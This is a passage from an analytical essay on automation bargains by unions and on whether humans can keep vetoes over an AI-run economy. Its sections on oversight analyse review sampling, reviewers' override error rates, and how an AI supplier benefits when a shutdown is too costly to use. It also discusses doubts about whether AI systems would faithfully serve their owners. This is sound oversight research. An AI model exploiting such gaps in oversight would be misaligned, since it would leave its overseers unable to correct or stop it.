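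In 1966 the union agreed to a contract that dropped the pay guarantee. Instead, a docker with 25 years in the industry could retire at 62 with $13,000, and he lost part of it if he stayed on longer. In July 1971 the dockers went on strike, partly over who would handle containers and whether they would have guaranteed work. They stayed out for 134 days in all, with a court-ordered break, and won 36 hours' guaranteed pay a week. Employers financed this with a charge on containers that other workers had packed or unpacked near the ports.

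The ILWU sold its work rules without losing its ability to strike, because employers still needed dockers, though for far fewer hours. Keesling's figures show total hours falling from 23.8 million in 1960 to 12.0 million in 1977, while the weighted tonnage of cargo nearly tripled. The trade journal AJOT quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who judged in 1979 that dockers had mostly accepted the machines because they made the work easier, and that their setback was temporary.

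That was probably true for the men who still had the jobs. Employers also kept the freedom to mechanize that they had bought in the 1960 agreement. During the dispute over automating Pier 400 in Los Angeles, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) cited that agreement as part of a long tradition of modernization.

East Coast dockers made a similar trade in 1964. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), accepted smaller gangs in New York in return for 1,600 hours' pay a year for dockers who regularly reported for work (Freeman 2000, *Working-Class New York*). In 1954 more than 35,000 men registered to work in the port. By 1989 about 8,000 were moving 50% more cargo.

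### Printers in New York

Few groups of workers have controlled a technology as tightly as New York's newspaper printers did. Even their foremen belonged to the union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. When an advertisement arrived already typeset from another shop, printers had the right to set it again. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* is named for this practice, which cost the publishers $1.2 million a year, according to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012).

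The printers' power came partly from timing, because a newspaper can't sell yesterday's edition. In December 1962 they struck four papers, and the owners of the others locked their workers out. The stoppage lasted 114 days. The settlement limited the use of punched tape to run typesetting machines, banned layoffs caused by the tape, and gave the unions part of the savings. Later, the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, but the union wanted half of the savings on wages. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, got rid of the computer instead, as TIME's *Unions* reports.

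Four of the seven papers closed within about four years of the victory. Some of their journalists blamed the strike, though other pressures, such as competition from television, had also weakened the papers.

In May 1974 the Daily News published without its printers. After that, a printers' strike could no longer stop publication as it had in 1962. Two months later, the printers' union, Local 6, signed an eleven-year contract that let the Daily News and the New York Times automate as much as they liked. In exchange, the papers guaranteed 1,785 printers a job for life, offered $2,500 to anyone who retired, and gave every printer a six-month paid leave. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *The Press*.

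The Times set its last edition in molten metal in July 1978. Some printers learned new work. *1966-2016* (Dunlap, 2016) describes one of them, Rudolph Stocker, who went from casting lines of type to laying out advertisements on a computer. Stocker was the last Times printer with the guarantee, and he left on May 18, 2016, almost 42 years after the contract. The union local he had joined stopped being independent in 1987, when it merged into the Communications Workers of America, according to NYU Libraries' *Bertram Powers Papers and Photographs*.

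One likely reason the printers got such generous terms after losing so much of their power is their age. Vanity Fair describes most of the men who walked out of the Times in 1962 as being in their forties, so many would have been within about ten years of retirement by 1974. A lifetime guarantee for a man of 55 costs much less than it sounds. The papers also still needed the printers' help during the changeover.

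The Washington Post made a similar deal in the same year. The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003) reports that the Post had about 1,000 printers. Around a fifth took a buyout when they signed, and the Post made another offer every two or three years. By October 1980 about 500 were left. The last of them accepted severance soon after their final contract expired in late 2000. Such guarantees also depend on the employer's survival. If the Herald Tribune had made the same promise in 1963, it would have protected jobs for only three years, because the paper closed in 1966.

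### Wapping

London's newspaper printers had similar control over production in the early 1980s. Journalists could have typed their articles straight into a computer, but the unions insisted that a printer type them again. Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, asked the unions to accept flexible working, a ban on strikes and an end to the closed shop, under which only union members could do the job. The unions refused, and about 5,500 workers went on strike on January 24, 1986.

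Murdoch had already equipped a new printing plant at Wapping, a couple of miles from Fleet Street, and had recruited members of the electricians' union to help run it. He dismissed the strikers and moved his four national papers there. Trucks delivered the papers, so sympathetic railway workers couldn't hold them up. British laws from the early 1980s barred the unions from spreading the dispute to other companies, and a court seized one union's funds.

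The unions gave up their fight with News International in February 1987, after just over a year of picketing. Their members received compensation but did not get their jobs back. The New York printers had also faced an employer who could publish without them, but they settled within months. News International had less reason than the New York employer to offer jobs for life, because it already had a plant, a workforce and a way to deliver its papers.

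### Dockers, writers and actors since 2023

The ILA, which had agreed to smaller work gangs in a 1964 deal, has recently opposed automation more firmly. In June 2024 it broke off contract talks over an automated truck gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama. In October, tens of thousands of its members went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They returned to work after being promised a 62% raise over six years, and the union and employers reached an agreement on automation in January 2025.

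The contract runs until September 30, 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment but lets ports introduce partly automated machines under agreed conditions. The union and the employers said the contract would protect current jobs and allow technology that creates more. As in 1964, the dockers have power because East Coast ports as a whole can't relocate, although importers can send some cargo through other coasts or countries.

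Hollywood's unions won limits on specific uses of AI in 2023. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days. Under its contract, AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't make writers use AI and must tell them if material they're given came from AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules that require studios to get actors' consent and pay them before creating or using digital copies of them.

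Neither contract banned AI. Studios could still experiment with it, and the writers' contract left the dispute over whether studios could train models on their scripts to be settled elsewhere. The writers' terms were set to expire on May 1, 2026, and the actors' on June 30, 2026, so each union had secured its rules for less than three years before it had to bargain again.

Video game performers struck over AI for almost eleven months, from July 2024 to June 2025. Their contract, which runs to October 2028, requires their consent for digital copies and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. Without such a clause, a company could use copies of the strikers' voices to finish the game they were refusing to work on. The clause doesn't stop a company from using performers outside the union or a synthetic voice that isn't based on any of the strikers.

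Unions elsewhere have raised similar demands. When Hyundai announced in January 2026 that it would put humanoid robots in its Georgia factory from 2028, its South Korean union said that no robot would enter its members' workplaces without an agreement. That may protect Korean workers from robots in their own plants, but it gives them no direct control over a plant in the United States. In the same month, nearly 15,000 nurses at private hospitals in New York City went on strike, mainly for better staffing and benefits but also for safeguards on AI.

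### How long the limits lasted

The older limits had often existed for years before anyone wrote them into a contract, so some of the dates below are approximate.

| Workers | Limit on automation | How long it lasted | What ended it | What existing workers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firemen | A fireman on most diesels | 26 years, 1937–1963 | Compulsory arbitration | Jobs for most long-serving men |
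| Canadian Pacific firemen | A fireman on most diesels | About 10 years, 1948–1958 | A failed strike | Jobs for men hired before April 1953 |
| West Coast dockers | Limits on sling loads | 23 years, 1937–1960 | A sale | A pay guarantee until 1966, and another from 1972 |
| New York printers | Limits on automated typesetting | 11 years, 1963–1974 | A sale | Jobs for life, the last until 2016 |
| London printers | Only printers could set type | No clear start, to 1986 | Dismissal and a move to a new plant | Compensation |
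| East Coast dockers | No fully automated equipment | Contract runs 6 years, to 2030 | Still in force | Current jobs |
| Screenwriters | AI can't count as a writer | First term of 2 years 7 months, to May 2026 | Fixed expiry date | Control over their own use of AI |
| Film and TV actors | Consent for digital copies | First term of 2 years 8 months, to June 2026 | Fixed expiry date | Payment for copies |
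| Game performers | Consent for digital copies | Contract runs 3 years 3 months, to October 2028 | Still in force | Payment for copies |

The recent contracts' terms are not directly comparable to how long the older limits lasted, because a term only sets when the two sides next have to bargain. Unions can renew a rule many times, as the firemen did. The older limits also lasted partly because the machines arrived slowly. The 1937 agreement applied to very few locomotives for its first several years. A hospital union that won a ban on AI today might have to defend it almost immediately, with the hospital already bearing its full cost.

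### Why members sell

Unions seem to sell their restrictions more often than they keep them. In four of the older disputes described here, on the docks of both coasts and at newspapers in New York and Washington, the union sold its restriction. In three others, the two groups of firemen and the London printers lost theirs against their will. The unions that sold generally got more for their members than those that lost.

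Much of the appeal is financial. Suppose a nurse earns $100,000 a year and will retire in ten years, and an AI system could do her work for $20,000 a year. The hospital could install the system and still pay her full wage until she retires. It would be $20,000 a year worse off for ten years, then $80,000 a year better off for as long as the work continued. At a discount rate of 5%, the net gain is worth about $830,000 today.

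The nurse loses no income, so she has little financial reason to refuse. The person who would have succeeded her loses a career, but may still be at school and has no vote in the union. A sale is especially attractive if most members are close to retirement, because the employer can afford to pay them well and they give up very little.

A union might refuse for other reasons. Nurses may worry about their patients, or want their children to have the same work. Younger members have more years of work to lose and may outvote the older ones. But the firemen who voted down the 1985 agreement were protecting their own craft, and even they had a majority of only three.

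### Who the contracts protected

The best-supported finding is that these contracts protect the workers who have the jobs rather than the jobs themselves. The 1963 arbitrators sorted firemen by length of service. The West Coast fund covered "present" registered dockers, and the New York guarantee named a closed group of 1,785 people. Freeman calls the security that printers and dockers won "a magnificent accomplishment" but finds that New York's unions generally couldn't preserve such jobs for the next generation.

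The West Coast pay guarantee of 1972 was a partial exception. It covered fully registered dockers as a class, so presumably a man who gained that status later could benefit too. New York's construction electricians went further. Their leader, Harry Van Arsdale, thought shorter hours were the answer to automation, and in January 1962 they won a 25-hour basic week after an eight-day strike. To help pay for it, the contract allowed employers to use more apprentices. The union took on 1,020 that year, including over 200 Black and Puerto Rican trainees, in a trade that had largely excluded both groups.

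The electricians' contract created jobs by spreading the work among more people, but fewer than its supporters had hoped, because most electricians still worked at least 30 hours a week with overtime. The electricians also had plenty of work when they made their demand, and no machine was close to doing their wiring. A hospital could likewise shorten nurses' hours and hire more of them, but its costs would rise just as AI-run care was getting cheaper.

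For a human-run sector, it matters a great deal whether a contract protects jobs or only the people who hold them now. A lifetime guarantee keeps skilled people on the payroll who may be able to step in if a machine fails, but it doesn't provide for training anyone new. The Times still had printers in 1990, long after it had stopped needing new ones, and a hospital ward staffed by nurses with the same guarantee would also empty as they retired.

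### When employers could do without the members

London and New York printers lost control after their employers found a way to publish without them. The Canadian firemen lost when trains ran without them. These cases fit the previous section's account of leverage, in which a strike has little force if production continues.

Employers can overcome union resistance just as effectively by moving the work. Freeman describes how the American Safety Razor Company announced in 1954 that it would leave Brooklyn for Virginia. Its union had agreed to a package of severance and relocation benefits, but the two sides fell out before signing it. Six hundred workers then occupied the factory for two weeks. The company moved anyway, withdrew the benefits, and took only 18 production workers with it. In a union survey six months after the plant closed, 74% of respondents were still out of work.

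The American firemen and the West Coast dockers fit this pattern less well. Railroads couldn't move their tracks, and a national strike was still a serious threat in 1963. The firemen lost because that threat led the government to step in. The dockers sold their work rules while they could still close every port on the coast. They expected a worse bargain later if they refused, which is probably why they didn't wait.

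Employers can therefore often end a restriction once they can operate without union members, but restrictions can also end while employers still need them. Relocation would be less of a threat at the hospital than at a razor factory, because patients need care nearby. The danger would come when administrators could keep the wards running through a nurses' strike with AI systems and a few managers. If nurses waited until then to settle, they would bargain from the same position as the London printers. If they settled earlier, they might get terms like the New York printers', but the hospital would still end up without nurses. A law requiring human nurses would be harder to bargain away, because union members couldn't give it up on their own.

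### The cases that people remember

These cases are a biased sample. They left a record because the unions were strong enough to win something and employers cared enough to fight over it. Most workers who lost jobs to machines never had a restriction on automation that they could sell to their employer. The cases also come mainly from the United States, with one dispute each from Canada and Britain, and strike law differs considerably among the three countries.

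The record is also biased in the other direction, because a clause that persuades an employer not to propose a machine creates no dispute for anyone to write about. In New York, the Transport Workers Union threatened a strike in 1961 over a driverless train on a short subway line. It won a rule that a motorman would ride on board during the trial and a promise of no layoffs under the contract. The city's transit agency found the savings disappointing and eventually abandoned the train. That counts as a restriction that held, though it's hard to say how much credit the union deserves.

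New York's elevator operators probably had a more typical experience. They nearly brought the city to a standstill by striking around the end of the Second World War. Passengers then learned to press the buttons themselves, and the number of operators fell from more than 24,000 in 1950 to about 11,000 in 1970. Their union won termination pay, pensions and retraining for some of them, but it couldn't slow the switch to self-service elevators.

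## Holding vetoes without running the economy

Some people hope that AI systems could do the work of a whole economy while people keep the right to stop or redirect them, much as passengers kept choosing the floor after push buttons replaced elevator operators. A human-run sector would then matter more for what it could block than for what it produced. A court, for example, could stop a merger even if it were tiny compared with the AI-run economy.

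### What a veto can do

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept. Adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference. A human board that took its opinions from the AI system it supervised would therefore add no check.

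The outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. Suppose data centers now get 20% of a country's electricity. A human council wants them to have 40%, and dislikes exceeding that figure as much as falling short of it. The AI-run firms want as much as they can get. If the firms make the proposals and the council can only accept or reject them, the firms can ask for just under 60%, which the council likes slightly better than staying at 20%. If the council makes the proposals, it can offer 40%, and the firms will accept because that is more than they have. The veto stops the firms from taking 80%, but the council needs the right to propose to redirect them.

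A veto also works only at a veto point, a place in a decision process where a person or body can stop an action. Much of gradual disempowerment never reaches one, because it happens through choices that nobody submits for approval, such as a firm leaving one vacancy unfilled or a student deciding not to train as an accountant.

### Power in law and power in fact

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) distinguishes de jure power, which institutions such as elections give people, from de facto power, which a group has through its wealth, weapons or ability to act together. In its model, landowners and workers compete over whether employers can hold wages down by force. Democracy gives the workers more de jure power, and the landowners respond by spending more on lobbying, capturing political parties or hiring paramilitaries.

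In the basic version, this extra spending exactly cancels out the workers' gain, so repression is equally likely with or without democracy. In another version, where landowners find it harder to abolish democracy than to change the labor rules, democracy can survive for a long time while the rules still favor the landowners. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a "captured democracy". One of their historical examples is the US South, where plantation owners kept a low-wage labor system after slavery ended, partly by preventing Black people from voting.

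The same reasoning applies if we replace the landowners with the owners of AI-run firms and the vote with a human veto. The more a veto costs the firms, the more they can gain by neutralizing it. The model also gives an advantage to small groups that can organize easily, such as a few AI firms.

But the exact cancellation depends on special assumptions. Acemoglu and Robinson find that if democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, it can become permanent. They recommend limiting the elite's actual power while reforming the law. For a human veto, that might mean restricting political spending by the firms it covers.

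### Owners who don't run their firms

Ownership might give people power in law and in fact. In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect full automation to cause wages to collapse but make most people much richer, because they will own property or receive government transfers. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Barnett has also compared people in such an economy to retirees, who live on savings, investments and public pensions.

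Barnett and colleagues' main example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could pay everyone more than $150,000 a year from the age of 18.

This shows that people can live very well on other people's work, but it is weak evidence about whether they keep control. Qataris elected part of their legislative council for the first time in 2021, and a referendum in 2024 ended those elections without making the citizens any poorer. The Qatari state can also deport a migrant worker who causes trouble, but removing the AI systems that run the power grid would be harder.

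Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich won't be able to block redistribution, because campaign money has only small effects on elections and legislation. If they are right, voters should find it easier to keep their benefits. But owning shares would then give people little influence over the state, so the ownership argument would have to rely on influence over firms.

Shareholders sometimes redirect firms they don't run. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the company's twelve board seats against management's wishes. It had the support of much larger shareholders, and it could rely on audited accounts to make its case and on courts to enforce the result. Most people who own shares through a pension fund never cast a vote like this, because the fund's managers vote for them.

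Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people. A basic income gives the least, since people influence firms only by electing the politicians who tax and regulate them. A state investment fund can also vote as a shareholder, even in firms that move abroad. If people own the shares themselves, they can vote without going through the state, and company rules could let minority shareholders veto some changes. People would have the most control if each citizen owned equipment with a shutdown switch, because they could then withdraw capital much as strikers withdraw labor. Trammell and Ho offer the switches mainly as an illustration and say that building them badly would be extremely risky.

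People's share of ownership could also gradually shrink. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a blog post, points out that index funds mostly hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. One commenter replies that people would probably keep most of the capital if AI systems faithfully served their owners, because the new firms would be working for them too. The main disagreement seems to be over whether AI systems would serve their owners faithfully, which owners would have to rely on if they couldn't check what the systems were doing.

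David Duvenaud doubts that such owners would be in charge of much. He told Wiblin in an interview that it would be scary to be a "useless head of state of this giant machine economy that you don't understand". He concedes that he has no decisive argument, and that AI systems might keep respecting property rights because keeping humans alive would require very little of them.

AI advisers could help the head of state understand her economy. A retiree who can't read a balance sheet can hire somebody who can, and an AI adviser would be cheaper. But the retiree would need a way to check the adviser, perhaps by comparing its advice with that of advisers from other companies. Her firm might also lose business to faster rivals while she thought about its decisions.

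### What a working veto needs

Someone with a veto needs time to consider a proposal and information about it, preferably from a source other than the system that proposed it. She must be able to tolerate the consequences of saying no, and someone must be able to enforce her refusal.

Time is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose AI systems in a national health service make two million decisions a day about treatment, staffing and supplies, and 500 human reviewers each spend 12 minutes on a case. In an eight-hour day each reviewer checks 40 cases, so the team checks 20,000, or 1% of the total. If the law required a reviewer to sign off on all two million, they would have about seven seconds for each.

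Checking only the riskiest cases would help, but perhaps not enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. Those systems did different work, but their review rates give some idea of the scale:

| Share of decisions reviewed | Cases a day | Reviewers needed |
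|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 500 |
| 29.6% | 592,000 | 14,800 |
| 39.2% | 784,000 | 19,600 |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |

Reviewers can do much more if they have the power to suspend the whole system. Suppose 2% of its decisions, or 40,000 a day, are wrong. A random 1% sample would contain about 400 of these errors, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 39,600 uncorrected. But the sample would measure the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, so the reviewers would notice a rise from 2% to 3% and could suspend the system. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of decisions. If the number of AI decisions grew 38-fold, as output does over 20 years in the earlier growth example, 500 reviewers could still measure the error rate just as well while checking only 0.03% of decisions.

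Sampling is less useful against rare errors. A fault that affected 20 patients a day would show up in the sample on fewer than one day in five.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes a plan that gives different powers to different overseers of an AI module. The module evaluates applicants, and the people watching it in real time can replace its evaluation of any applicant with their own. Other overseers look for problems across many cases and can stop the module altogether.

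The power to shut down a whole AI system is only useful if people can manage without it. Suppose a fault in a health service's AI system is doing $10 million of damage a day, but suspending the system would cost $50 million a day in cancelled treatment. A sensible minister would leave the system running while someone tried to fix the fault. The AI supplier would know this, so the veto would put little pressure on it to prevent faults that cost less than a shutdown.

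Enforcement might be the hardest condition to meet. When the minister gives an order to an AI-run supplier, she needs a way to act if the supplier ignores it, such as staff who can disconnect the machines.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that assign people to check government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and their presence can make a flawed system look safe. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

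Later experiments mostly support his concern. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. They followed a discriminatory AI system's advice as often as a fair one's.

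AI advice can still make reviewers more accurate overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt lawsuits in which the person sued hasn't responded, so no one argues her side. AI help seems to have improved reviewers' accuracy on all seven legal requirements. Accuracy rose from 78% to 87% on whether the debt was recent enough to sue over. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, reviewers with AI help tended to do slightly worse than those without it.

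The influence of AI advice varies widely between studies. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one laboratory study in which advice changed participants' predictions in only 7% of cases. Several more recent studies found that people often overrode AI recommendations. People can also reject correct advice, so overriding isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, participants given an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

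That result is awkward for anyone defending a veto on grounds of accuracy. Let e be the share of the AI system's decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that reviewers reject, and f the share of right ones that they also reject. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, and every rejection of a wrong decision leads to a right one, review improves accuracy only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f

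Suppose reviewers reject 60% of wrong decisions and 3% of right ones. Review then improves accuracy only while the AI system's error rate is above about 4.8%. At a 2% error rate, the team of 500 would correct 240 mistakes a day and introduce 588. As AI improves, the case for removing the reviewers gets stronger, even if they are as good as ever.

Better working conditions might improve c and f. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong, telling them clearly that they may override the system, and ensuring that overrides don't hurt their careers when managers measure throughput. A low error rate also doesn't settle decisions that depend on what people want, such as treatment near the end of life.

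### Laws that require a human

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

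These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Once they apply, Article 14 will mostly guarantee that a person can intervene, without requiring her to make the decision herself. It also can't supply a tolerable alternative to the AI system, which she would need for stopping it to be worthwhile.

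An older EU rule, in the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machines. SCHUFA, a German company that calculated credit scores for lenders, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. In 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Courts can therefore treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it, at least when somebody brings a case.

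In 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. The effect of a ban like this depends on how much a manager has to do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. It would change very little if she could just sign off after seven seconds, but if she has to look into the case herself, the employer has to give her time to do it and the worker has someone to appeal to.

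In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few vetoes are as important, but the statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also doesn't address what leaders would know when they decided. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning prepared by an AI system. This veto does have a big advantage over most others, because not launching is usually tolerable.

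### A veto that nobody uses

A bill in the British Parliament still becomes law only with the monarch's assent. William III refused assent to five public bills between 1692 and 1696. The last refusal came in March 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill to organize a militia in Scotland. Her ministers advised this because a French fleet was bringing a rival claimant to the throne to Scotland, and they feared the militia would join him.

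Parliament never repealed the royal veto. Monarchs came to depend on ministers who could command a majority in the House of Commons, which controlled taxation, and a king who blocked their bills risked losing the government he needed. After two centuries without a refusal, using the veto had become a constitutional risk. George V considered vetoing Irish home rule in 1914 but gave his assent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, monarchs first lost de facto power, and disuse then made it very hard to recover.

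Other monarchs were bypassed or lost their veto when they tried to use it. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law legalizing abortion. The government declared him temporarily unable to reign and signed it without him, and parliament reinstated him within two days. When Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg said in 2008 that he wouldn't approve a euthanasia law, parliament amended the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval.

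By contrast, US presidents have vetoed more than 2,500 bills, and Congress has overridden fewer than 5% of those vetoes. A president has the support of voters and a party, which Baudouin and Henri lacked on these questions. A human council with a veto over AI-run firms would likewise need supporters, such as voters or the grid crews discussed earlier, who could retaliate against anyone who ignored it.

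*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that the ability to deliberate also declines when people don't use it. Votes and budgets continue, but people lose the expertise to contest what AI systems recommend. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even where it is slower and less efficient. In the paper's simulations, more conventional safeguards only postpone an irreversible loss of capacity, from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't a forecast, but the British case suggests that the mechanism is real.

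### Whether veto holders need to have done the work

People often refuse things they couldn't do themselves. A patient can turn down an operation without knowing any surgery, because she knows what she is willing to go through. Jurors with no training in police work can acquit a defendant. But the patient can't judge whether the surgeon has described the operation honestly, so she needs a second opinion from someone who has performed it.

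The shareholders who challenged ExxonMobil also relied on that kind of knowledge. Most of the investors who voted for Engine No. 1's candidates had never run a refinery, but the candidates had long experience in energy, and one had been chief executive of an oil refiner.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and as an engineer he knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. Petrov could make this judgment without ever having launched a missile, but he needed enough experience with the warning system to doubt an alert that it rated as certain.

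Experience alone doesn't guarantee good judgment. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial treated patients for a living, and the planted errors still misled many of them. But people with no experience would have had even less basis for questioning the machine's answer. Reviewers who only review may also lose the skill they started with. A health service could have its reviewers spend half of each week treating patients, but it would then need 1,000 reviewers instead of 500 to check the same 1% of decisions, as well as wards where people still made the decisions.

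## Enclaves and dual economies in history

If a health service kept a few human-run wards open to train its reviewers, those wards would be an enclave, a small area that works by older rules inside a larger economy. Several past enclaves lasted a century or more beside richer, faster-growing neighbors. Their histories help show whether people in enclaves keep any influence over the economy around them or only survive alongside it.

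### Two economies in one country

In a dual economy, a modern sector and a traditional one exist side by side and follow different rules. The idea comes from the Dutch economist J. H. Boeke, who wrote in 1910 about the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. According to W. F. Wertheim's encyclopedia article *Economy, Dual*, Dutch economists had expected Javanese peasants to copy the European plantations around them and prosper. By about 1900 this clearly hadn't happened, and officials spoke of "diminishing welfare". Boeke thought this was because peasants responded to social needs more than economic ones, and because the arrival of mature capitalism had kept them from gradually developing their own form of it.

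Wertheim says hardly any informed scholar would now accept Boeke's theory as Boeke stated it, but he thinks many of Boeke's observations were sound. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later described how Java's farmers, as their numbers grew, divided land and work ever more finely so that everyone had some claim to a living. The extra output fed the extra people but didn't raise living standards. A human-run sector that had to take in everyone displaced by AI could have the same result. If twenty nurses share the work of ten on the same budget, each earns half as much.

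In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, Lewis (1954) explains how workers move from a subsistence sector to a capitalist one. The capitalist sector uses capital that people can produce more of, such as machines and buildings. The subsistence sector is everything else, including most family farms. In a crowded country these farms have more workers than they need, so a son can leave without reducing the harvest. But he won't leave for less than he could consume at home. Employers in the capitalist sector therefore have to pay at least what people get on the farm, and Lewis says they usually pay at least 30% more.

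Employers reinvest part of their profits in more capital and hire more people at the same wage. Almost all the gains from growth go to profits until the surplus of workers runs out.

These terms give employers a reason to keep farmers poor. Suppose a farm provides 100 units of income per person, and a plantation worker produces 200. The planter pays the worker 130 and keeps 70. If better seeds raised farm incomes to 150, the planter would have to pay 195 and would keep only 5. Lewis writes that plantation owners therefore don't want new seeds or techniques to reach the peasants, and often use their influence in government accordingly.

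The crowded economies he described also contained many jobs that existed mainly for social reasons. In Barbados, 16% of the population worked in domestic service. Businesses in poor countries employed "messengers" who contributed almost nothing, because the local code of behavior favored giving people work and because having servants brought prestige. This is an uncomfortable precedent for Imas's relational sector. Wealthy people may employ many people whose work they could do without, but those employees have little bargaining power.

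An AI-run sector wouldn't need workers from the human-run one, so it wouldn't benefit from keeping nurses poor to hold down its own wages. It would also have few jobs for nurses who wanted to leave.

### Weavers and small factories in India

Machine-made yarn and cloth destroyed much of India's hand spinning in the 19th century, but hand weaving survived. Weavers bought cheap factory yarn and made saris and other cloth that mills couldn't easily match. This left them dependent on the mills, and the Indian government later had to require spinning mills to pack some of their yarn in the form that handlooms use.

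Mohandas Gandhi made hand-spun, handwoven cloth a symbol of the independence movement, which won weavers sympathy far beyond their villages. From 1950 the Indian government reserved some kinds of cloth for them. A 1985 law reserved 22 kinds of article, which the government later cut to 11. Powerloom owners, most of whom ran small workshops with electric looms, fought the law in court until they lost in 1993, and many kept copying the reserved goods afterward.

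India's handloom censuses counted about 6.7 million weavers and related workers in 1987–88, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. In the 2019–20 census, around two thirds of weaving households earned less than 5,000 rupees (about $70) a month. In 2020 the government abolished the board through which weavers had advised it since 1992. Handweaving is still one of the world's largest craft industries, but weavers have very little say over the rest of India's textile industry.

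India also protected small manufacturers. From 1967 it reserved certain products for firms whose investment in machinery stayed below a limit. The list grew from 47 items to more than 1,000 by 1996. An expert committee called the choice of products "arbitrary". Larger firms that already made a reserved product could continue, but generally couldn't expand their output unless they exported most of it.

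After India opened up to trade in 1991, the policy still stopped big Indian firms from entering these markets, but small firms now had to compete with imports. The government began removing products from the list in 1997 and removed the last of them in 2015.

*In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) uses the staggered removals to measure the protection's effects. It tracks factories from 2000 to 2007 and compares those whose products had already come off the list with those whose products hadn't. Small factories that had made a reserved product cut both employment and output by nearly 6% after the product lost protection. Factories that moved into the newly opened markets increased employment by 7.7% and output by 26%.

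They also compared districts and found that the average district's exposure to the reform was associated with a 6% rise in factory employment, with no sign that workers had moved into informal workshops. The government had reserved products largely to create jobs, so the policy seems to have worked against its purpose.

One reason is that the shield penalized growth. A small firm that invested too much could have its output frozen or lose the right to make its product. When the investment limit stopped applying to factories already making reserved products, those just below it increased their investment most. A rule that protected a clinic only while it used little AI might have a similar effect, because the clinic would have to turn down useful equipment to stay protected.

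The job gains are a poor guide to what would happen if AI-run firms entered a protected market, because India's new entrants hired people. The decline of the small factories is more relevant, since it began as soon as their larger rivals could compete.

### British landowners

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Inheritance arrangements kept their estates intact, and many of the owners sat in the House of Lords, which could veto any bill.

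Railways and steamships then brought cheap grain from North America. The price of English wheat fell by more than half between the late 1870s and 1894, and farm rents fell by around a quarter. Farming's share of British national income fell from about 20% in 1851 to about 6% in 1901, mostly because the rest of the economy grew faster, as in the earlier example of a human-run sector that grows while its share shrinks.

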